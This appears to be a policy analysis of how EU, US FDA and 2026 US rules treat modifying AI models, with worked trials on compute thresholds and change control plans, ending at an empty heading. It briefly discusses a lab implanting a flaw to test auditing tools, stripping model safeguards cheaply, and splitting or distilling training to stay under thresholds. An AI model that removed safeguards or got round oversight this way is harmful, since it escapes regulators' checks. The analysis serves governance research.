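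The chemistry group would be at risk of conviction if its training also improved the model's ability to design chemical weapons. A court would then presume a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. To convict the group of recklessness, it would still have to find that the researchers had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead where a reasonable person with their knowledge would have stopped. Carefully filtering the training data would help the group's defence, but using less compute would not by itself make the run legal. The company in trial 4 would face similar charges if its frontier model became better at hacking, and a charge of intentional work if the company had intended that improvement.

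A separate offence covers work on automating AI research. It applies when an AI system shapes the research's goals or methods and no person has approved them before each major stage. The activities covered include testing AI systems and choosing how to evaluate them. The automated investigator that looked for hidden flaws in *AuditBench* might therefore be illegal if it chose its own tests, even though its purpose was to find dangerous models. A laboratory could avoid the offence by having a person approve each stage in advance, but this would slow its audits.

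## The European Union's rules on changing an AI model

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows people to modify AI, but certain changes trigger legal duties such as testing the changed product, documenting it and reporting serious incidents. Researchers can run most experiments without government permission, so how much the Act hinders useful research depends on how demanding these duties are and who has to meet them.

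The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Whether a change matters under the Act depends on what the change does to a high-risk system, or mainly on how much computation it took if the model is general-purpose.

### Changing a high-risk system

A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Medical devices and other products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law can also be high-risk if they contain AI. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document it and make sure that people can oversee it. The system must pass a conformity assessment against these requirements before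 release. The requirements will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for these modifications. Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The reassessment can be shorter than the first, because the Commission's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the change does not affect.

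A provider can avoid reassessment by describing future changes in the first assessment, including how a system that keeps learning may develop. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. If they make it narrow, more of the later work falls on customers who adapt the product.

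One of his examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
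- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist through the seller's own settings page.
- The seller replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

The settings page is the most awkward case because the retailer may change who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data.

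Schnurr's hospital example shows that a change can pass the test and still cause trouble elsewhere. The hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk of dying or suffering major complications after surgery. A second uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how sensitive the ward alarms should be. A fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

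The maker of the risk score then retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The first assessment covered this update, so the maker doesn't need a new one. But the anaesthetic and alarm systems were designed around the old scores. If the update moves a patient from high to low risk, for instance, the ward alarm becomes less sensitive for that patient, although nobody has tested the alarm with the new scores. No company has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear who should reassess the systems together. Pre-approved changes, which the US also allows for medical AI, save companies from repeated assessments, but each approval covers only one product.

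People can also become providers without modifying anything. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that builds a CV filter on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. On Hacker and Holweg's strict reading in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening immediately makes its company a provider, even if a person checks the results. CERRE finds the position less clear when staff rank candidates themselves and use a chatbot only to summarise CVs. It is less clear still when an AI agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

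### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so there is no first assessment to compare a change with. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

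The usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token makes the rule easier to picture. If a developer trained a model with N parameters on D tokens, and a modifier trains all of it on d more, the share is

6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier crosses the threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed limit would allow much less new data for a large model than for a small one.

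Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. A modifier who doesn't know the figure and cannot estimate it must use a fallback based on the thresholds at which the Act's duties usually begin: 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk.

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Compute known, or possible to estimate | One third of the original compute |
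| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Modifiers can estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the model's design, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Compute spent on safety evaluations or on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, does not count toward the threshold. Neither does compute spent on exploratory experiments that only teach researchers how to train better.

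The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document it, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. A provider based outside the EU must also have a representative there. Anyone who releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

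These concessions do not apply if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

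The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so someone who modifies a model using less than a third of the compute used to train the original has little reason to expect a fine.

### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI that people develop and use solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI before its release, including commercial work. Neither exemption sets a limit on compute. Both lift only the duties in the Act itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, retains the condition in Article 2(8) that pre-release work must follow other EU law. A hospital must still protect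 its patients' data, for example.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Such tests can harm people as much as a finished product can. If the exemption covered them, a company could avoid the Act for years by calling its product a test.

Article 60 allows developers to run these tests on high-risk systems under certain conditions. The developer must have a testing plan, register the test, and obtain informed consent from the people involved. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already in use, supervise the test. A test that meets the conditions does not count as a release. Consent could be a serious obstacle for a system that sorts emergency patients, many of whom cannot give it.

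Amendments that took effect in 2026 extend this route. The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft. The extended testing rules began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

CERRE points out that general-purpose models have no equivalent of Article 60. Their developers often put unreleased versions on public comparison sites, show them to a random share of users, or give selected customers a private preview. Each practice could count as exempt research or as a release that triggers all the duties. A strict reading would discourage developers from finding faults before a full launch, while a loose one would let them serve large numbers of people under the name of testing.

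Medical researchers have a similar difficulty. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, records requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and product development. Part of the difficulty is the word "solely". A drug company may use a model only in its own laboratory, but to choose compounds it hopes to sell. A hospital may run a study in which the model's advice also affects patients' treatment. Both are doing research, but neither can be certain that research is the model's sole purpose.

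### What happens to the sample trials

| Trial | Compared with the one-third threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospital fine-tunes a small model | About 1/120,000, if the model is Qwen3-8B | No model duties, but high-risk duties once it is in use |
| 2. Safety laboratory implants a flaw | At most about 1/80 | Free |
| 3. University trains a model on chemistry | About 1/12, if the original took 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Free |
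| 4. Company trains its own frontier model further | The rule applies only to outsiders | Allowed, with continuing duties |

The hospital has the smallest training run of the three non-commercial groups but may have the heaviest duties. Fine-tuning the model and testing it on old records are exempt as research. But Annex III covers systems that sort emergency patients, so using the model on patients would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a conformity assessment, documentation and a risk management system. It is sensible to impose these duties when the model is used on patients, since the danger comes from its advice to doctors, but they may be more than one hospital can manage for one model.

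The safety laboratory can implant its flaw and test its auditing tools freely. It would stay below the threshold even if it did not know the original model's compute and had to use the lowest fallback figure.

If the chemistry group modifies a model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its run of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP is well below a third of the original compute, which is 1.3 × 10^24. The original developer used about 18 trillion tokens, so the group could add up to 6 trillion, and it plans to add half a trillion. The draft treaty's post-training limit would have prohibited the same run.

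This result depends on information the group may not have. If the original developer had not published its compute or the amount of its training data, and the group could not estimate them, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same run would then be more than three times the threshold. The extra duties would apply only if the group released the model, and they would be bearable, though a copyright policy could take real work if the data included journal articles. Still, it is odd that the group's duties would grow because another company didn't publish its figures.

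The company in trial 4 remains the provider of its own model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after pre-training starts as development of the same model, so further training requires no approval. The company must update its documentation and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. If the model had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP before the new run, the extra 5 × 10^24 would take it past 10^25. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this would happen, normally while it was still planning the run.

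### Is compute the right measure?

The main weakness of the one-third rule is that a small modification can make a model much more dangerous. Removing a model's safeguards with ten examples, for instance, would take far less compute than the threshold. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful chatbot on hate speech from the website 4chan. The organisation would use too little compute to become a provider. The original developer would have no duty to test somebody else's modification, which it might not even know about. A chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so it is possible that nobody would have to check the result.

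The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, but defends it on the grounds that developers can estimate it fairly easily and that it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number. Small firms in particular need a test they can apply without hiring specialists. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold in 2025, but expected more to do so as people used more compute on them. It may change the rule.

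The guidelines also partly answer the example of the hate-speech chatbot. They justify the duties on large modifications on the grounds that the original provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such changes. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee and plan for smaller changes, such as the removal of safeguards. This reasoning does not cover less powerful models, because their providers have no duty to assess systemic risk.

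Hacker, of the European University Viadrina, and Holweg, of Oxford, propose a compute and consequence scanning (CCS) test, which would keep the compute threshold and also require every modifier to carry out a consequence scan. The method comes from engineering, where companies list the ways a product could fail and rank each by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice it. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute the change took.

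The scan also covers changes that involve no training. For example, connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files would raise concern, although connecting it to an ordinary company archive normally would not. Fine-tuning on a manufacturer's well-kept records would usually pass, but fine-tuning on news reports about named people might not, because the model could begin to generate false claims that they committed crimes.

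Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise. It would fit the Act's focus on risk, but they concluded that many small firms would lack the skills or staff to do the testing. A scan takes less work because the modifier mostly has to think about the data and the intended use.

A scan would catch the hate speech, but it would probably miss side effects that nobody expects, such as bad behaviour on unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Finding those requires testing the finished model. Modifiers would also be judging their own work, and they would have a good reason to find no major risk.

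The CCS test would change little for the hospital, which has high-risk duties anyway, or for the company in trial 4. The chemistry group would have to consider whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon, which is reasonable. The safety laboratory makes its model worse on purpose, so the model would fail the scan if the flaw were serious. The research exemption would protect the laboratory as long as the model stayed there, but the laboratory could become a provider if it shared the model publicly so that others could test their auditing tools. A legislator who adopted the test would need to allow for such sharing.

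Developers can also stay below a compute threshold, for example by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller one can have much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of its official compute. Hacker and Holweg would presume that the smaller model is as capable as the larger one unless there is evidence against it. The Commission can already deal with the worst cases individually, because it can designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its compute.

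Another way is to divide the work among several firms. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The addition is less than a third of the original, but the total is above 10^25, the threshold for systemic risk. An earlier draft of the guidelines would have made the second firm a provider, and Hacker and Holweg supported that rule. The section on modifiers in the final version omits this rule and does not explain how to add up successive changes by different firms. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the second firm had significantly changed the model's risk, but it would have to make that case itself.

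CERRE describes the same gap for high-risk systems, where a long series of routine updates can add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification. He adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra paperwork.

### Small modifiers and the alternatives

A hospital or a five-person company may abandon a useful project because it cannot tell whether the project would make it a provider. Hacker and Holweg advise firms to arrange their work and contracts to reduce the chance of becoming providers. They also warn that a company that puts its own name on somebody else's model could become responsible for it, and suggest using a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" instead.

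According to CERRE, a recital in the Act frees models modified only for an organisation's own use from the duties for general-purpose models if they are not essential to a service for outsiders, do not affect people's rights and pose no systemic risk. Each condition leaves room for doubt. For example, a model that a company uses in its back office may gradually become necessary for serving customers, although nobody decided to release it.

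The Act can also encourage the original developer to forbid changes. Article 25 requires the provider of an AI system to give information and technical access to anyone who turns it into a high-risk system. As Schnurr described the rule in June 2026, before the latest amendments, the provider could avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not make the system high-risk. A cautious company therefore has reason to include this ban in its contracts, which would stop customers from adapting the product for hospitals or schools even though the law permits it.

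Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with worked examples for engineers. EU guidance on medical software already does this, with a flowchart. His paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would gain from lighter rules on updates. But clear lists would help a small hospital more than a large company with its own legal department.

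Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out three broad options a few months before the Commission issued its guidelines. Each has a different weakness:

- **Regulate modifiers directly.** They could have to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But they may know too little about the original model to find the risks, and a single rule would suit few of them.
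- **Regulate the original developers.** They could have to build in safeguards and limit what others can change. But they cannot predict every modification, and the regulator might have no power to step in when the safeguards fail.
- **Add no new regulation.** Governments could explain how existing liability law applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance. This would burden research least, but might not prevent serious harm.

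Besides rules for original developers, they recommend voluntary guidance for both groups, and they want governments to keep watching what modifiers do.

The EU combines parts of all three. It puts most duties on original developers and adds some for the largest modifications. Liability law covers some of the rest. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, and would have to compensate people harmed by a defect. Liability allows experiments without prior approval, which suits work whose harms are limited and easy to trace. It is a poor remedy when dangerous weights have spread across the internet and the person who altered them is anonymous or has no money.

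### Postponed dates and missing guidelines

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in the summer of 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules for purposes listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices and similar products from 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are still missing.

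The postponement creates a new reason not to modify a system. High-risk systems already in use before these dates fall under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A hospital can keep running an older system unchanged without meeting the new requirements, but would have to meet all of them if it made a major improvement, so some owners will probably leave a mediocre system alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, which limits the problem for part of the public sector.

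Other amendments make compliance easier. Smaller companies can submit simpler technical documentation, and the law now specifies what help an original provider must give to anyone who takes over its duties. Where the law on medical devices protects patients at least as well as the AI Act, the EU will limit the overlapping requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to work out the details, as Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains.

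The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and published a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft covers connected systems and AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This could help classify a chain like the one in Schnurr's hospital, but not determine who must reassess it after an update. The consultation closed in July, and on 20 November The Legal 500 reported that the Commission had still not adopted a final version.

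The Commission has promised separate guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. Until they appear, a hospital that wants to retrain a high-risk system each year must decide for itself, from the wording of Article 3(23), whether a small shift in accuracy between groups of patients affects compliance.

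## US approval of changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical devices before sale since 1976, and companies also need its permission for many later changes. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. Most new devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. A new kind of device with lower risk can use a third route, called De Novo.

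A company must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. It can usually make smaller changes without applying again if it records them in its own files. These rules suit devices whose designs stay the same for years. They are awkward for AI because retraining can alter a model's answer for any patient, so it often counts as a significant change.

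Models need retraining because conditions change. A model that reads scans can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different group of patients. If every retraining needs a new application, hospitals keep using the less accurate version while the retrained one waits for review. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning they could not adapt during use.

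### How a change control plan works

The FDA can approve a list of future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a company doesn't need a new application for a change that follows an approved plan. The EU's allowance for changes foreseen in the first assessment has the same purpose.

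The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, how often the company expects to make it, and whether software or people will carry it out. It also states whether every customer will get the same version or the model will adapt to each hospital. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the company can test.

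The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The company sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and not release that version.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

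The FDA illustrates what a plan can cover with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting unstable patients | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Running on more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering a version for patients |
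| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at each site | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes, and supporting more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

In the feeding-tube example, the company trains a new function that detects collapsed lungs on the same images and finds it as accurate as the old one, but must still apply for FDA approval. This is reasonable, because the plan contained no tests for collapsed lungs and missing one has different consequences. The ventilator example is stricter. The FDA had already approved the change, but the company must also apply because it cannot use the reference standard it promised. Without this rule, however, a company whose model failed a test could look for an easier one.

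A company that departs from its plan risks having its device seized or facing a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

One company has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients.

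### A yearly retraining in numbers

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The numbers in this example are invented. When it is authorised, the model detects 92% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of scans without one. The plan allows the company to retrain it once a year on new scans from the same types of scanner, then test it on 1,000 scans with bleeds and 1,000 without.

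A sample gives only an estimate of accuracy, so the plan applies its limits to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of scans the model gets right and n is the number of scans. The lower end must be at least 90% for scans with bleeds and 88% for scans without.

| Retrained version | Bleeds detected (lower end) | Clean scans cleared (lower end) | Result |
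|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 93% (91.4%) | 91% (89.2%) | Released |
| Year 2 | 91% (89.2%) | 92% (90.3%) | Rejected |
| Year 3 | 94% (92.5%) | 89% (87.1%) | Rejected |

By the end of the first year, changes among the hospitals' patients have reduced the original model's detection rate to 88%. The company can release the year 1 version as soon as it passes. If the company had to wait six months for a new authorisation, and its customers saw 20,000 brain bleeds a year, the old model would miss about 500 more bleeds than the new one during the wait. Radiologists would still read those scans, but some patients would wait longer for treatment.

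The year 2 version fails even though its measured detection rate is above 90%, because the true rate could be below that. The year 3 version finds more bleeds but raises too many false alarms. Testing also takes a lot of data. With 200 scans of each kind instead of 1,000, even the year 1 version would fail, because the lower bound on its detection rate would drop to 89.5%.

Fixed limits also prevent a slow decline in performance. If each version only had to come within 2 percentage points of the one before, five retrainings could reduce detection from 92% to 82%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version just before it.

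A plan also spreads the cost of review over several changes. In the earlier calculation with 100 trials and an application cost of 0.1 units, review was the best option only when the loss per harmful trial was between about 4.9 and 75.5. If one application covered five changes, the cost per change would fall to 0.02 and the range would widen to between about 2.9 and 83.5. This optimistically assumes that reviewing a whole plan costs no more than reviewing one change.

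### Testing an unapproved device on patients

Developers often have to test a device on patients to show that it deserves authorisation. The investigational device exemption, in Part 812 of the FDA's regulations, allows them to do this in a clinical study. If the device poses a significant risk, the developer needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board (an ethics committee). The FDA has 30 days to object to an application. A study of a lower-risk device needs only the board's approval, though the developer must still follow some of the FDA's rules.

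The developer must monitor the study, report unexpected harm and usually obtain patients' informed consent. It may not market the device or charge more than it needs to recover its costs. It can make some changes to the device based on what it learns during the study, if the basic design stays the same and it notifies the FDA within five working days. More significant changes need approval first.

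Aviation similarly separates finished products from experiments. Williams and colleagues include the certification of aircraft modifications among their case studies. In the United States, a major alteration, such as one that could appreciably affect an aircraft's strength or handling, needs technical data approved under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. Some design changes also need a supplemental type certificate. Mechanics can make minor alterations without this approval.

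An engineer can apply for an experimental certificate to test a new aircraft design. The certificate permits test flights but forbids carrying paying passengers, and the FAA normally keeps early flights away from crowded areas. AI developers can similarly limit the danger by keeping an altered model inside a laboratory, as in sample trial 2. But if the model's weights leak, no regulator can stop their use the way the FAA can ground an experimental aircraft after a bad flight.

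### The hospital's two routes

The hospital in sample trial 1 can fine-tune its emergency model and test it on old records without FDA approval. The agency may become involved once the model starts to influence patient care. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the FDA as relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. However, a nurse who sees only an urgency score has little to review, and little time to review it in a busy emergency department. Federal rules also exempt licensed practitioners from filing 510(k) notifications for devices they make or alter solely for their own practice, but it is unclear whether a whole hospital could use this exemption.

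If the FDA treats the model as a device, the natural first step is a study under the investigational device exemption. The level of risk would depend largely on how staff used the model. If its output determined who waited, an error could delay treatment for a dying patient, so the study would probably need the FDA's approval. If nurses made their own decisions first and saw the model's output afterwards, the ethics committee might classify the study as lower risk. The committee could also waive consent if the study posed only minimal risk. For riskier emergency research, the FDA allows exceptions to consent only under strict conditions, including consultation with the local community.

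A change control plan would help if the hospital wanted to retrain the model every year, but the hospital would first have to get the model authorised, with the plan as part of the application. That is a lot of work for one hospital, which might not have enough patients to test each version properly. A company selling to many hospitals could do it more easily. Its plan could include separate retraining for each site, as in the FDA's ventilator example, so the hospital would get a model adapted to its own patients without becoming a manufacturer.

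The hospital's model would also be a new kind of device for the FDA, because it is a language model. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, which produces text or images. The hospital's best argument would be that its model can only assign an urgency level, so testers can check each answer against the correct one, as they would with a conventional model.

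### How many devices have plans

Few companies have used the new system. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 of the 43 for 2023 and 2025.

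The public often cannot see exactly what the FDA approved. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues checked public documents for four elements of each plan: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. A hospital that buys a device without this information may not know how the device could change.

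Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and think unidentified barriers remain. One barrier may be that a company must predict its changes and design the tests before it has seen how the device performs in ordinary use. It can add a plan later, but only through another application. Some companies may also not intend to retrain their models, or may expect to make only changes too small to need approval.

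Evidence on performance after authorisation is limited. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had been involved in 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which points to weak initial testing more than to gradual decline. But recalls are a poor way to detect gradual decline, because a model that slowly gets worse may never prompt one.

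The harm from delayed updates is even less certain. A surgeons' white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warns that without good plans, reviews could delay improvements that would benefit patients. This is a plausible prediction, not a count of delayed updates or harmed patients. The low number of plans also doesn't show how many useful updates companies have abandoned.

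In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for radiology and so had a commercial interest in the outcome, asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review. It called the existing process "burdensome and ill-suited" to fast-changing AI, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing the risk of false results, differences in performance between devices and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

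Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency pointed companies to change control plans instead of an exemption. It also rejected the idea that an earlier clearance proves a company competent to make the next device. The distinction between plans and exemptions is sensible because a plan relaxes control over changes the FDA has examined, while an exemption would have relaxed it over devices the agency had never seen.

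### Models without a single purpose

The FDA reissued its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and its priorities for 2026 included final guidance on plans for medical devices in general. By September 2026, a forum of medical device regulators from several countries had published its own guidance on plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Such plans work best for a device with a defined purpose and a measurable result, such as finding brain bleeds.

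On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can accept almost any question and give different answers to similar ones. Nobody can test every possible conversation. The intended use of a chatbot is also hard to define, because one that starts by giving general information may end up directing a patient's treatment.

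The device maker may not control the changes either. Many companies build on another developer's model, and that developer can update it without asking them. A change control plan cannot describe an update the company doesn't know about. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA asked whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to these updates. Model developers could also give the agency confidential information about their models, but the device maker would remain responsible for evaluating the finished product.

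According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes to generative devices, from keeping internal records to getting authorisation in advance, with change control plans as one option. For a device's first evaluation, the agency suggests an approach modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed. The device would take standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety, and the company would then confirm the device's performance on real or realistic cases, for example by running it in the background without letting it affect patients' care.

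In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Adrienne Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, points out that the paper does not explain how to set acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. Without these criteria, a regulator cannot tell whether a retrained version has passed. She also notes that performance may drift when nobody has made a distinct change, so nothing would trigger a new test. She thinks change control plans could help, but the company would need to test the device regularly as well as after each update.

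The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. It is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. MedTech Dive reported that one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

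The discussion paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reported that the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance. Meanwhile, the agency has given "breakthrough" status to at least two generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays. This status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

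Outside medicine, a regulator could approve a change control plan for a frontier model only if it knew what to measure. The company in trial 4 might promise that further training would not raise its model's scores on tests of hacking or chemical weapons design above fixed limits. Approving such a plan would be quicker than approving each training run, but it would protect the public only against the dangers the tests covered. Under a plan that set limits for political neutrality alone, the regulator would have allowed the retrained Qwen model, whose safety score fell.

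## The US restrictions on frontier models in 2026

Congress has not given any agency the power to approve frontier models the way the FDA approves medical devices. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These measures controlled access to finished models, but they also affect people who want to change models, because a company has less reason to improve a model it may not be able to release. Researchers are affected too, because they use frontier models to write code and test other AI systems.

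### A voluntary review

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that could help design chemical weapons but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside this definition. The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners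 who would receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. According to TechTarget, an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days.

Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. Under the order's terms, a company could therefore decline the review and release its model.

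### The letter of 12 June

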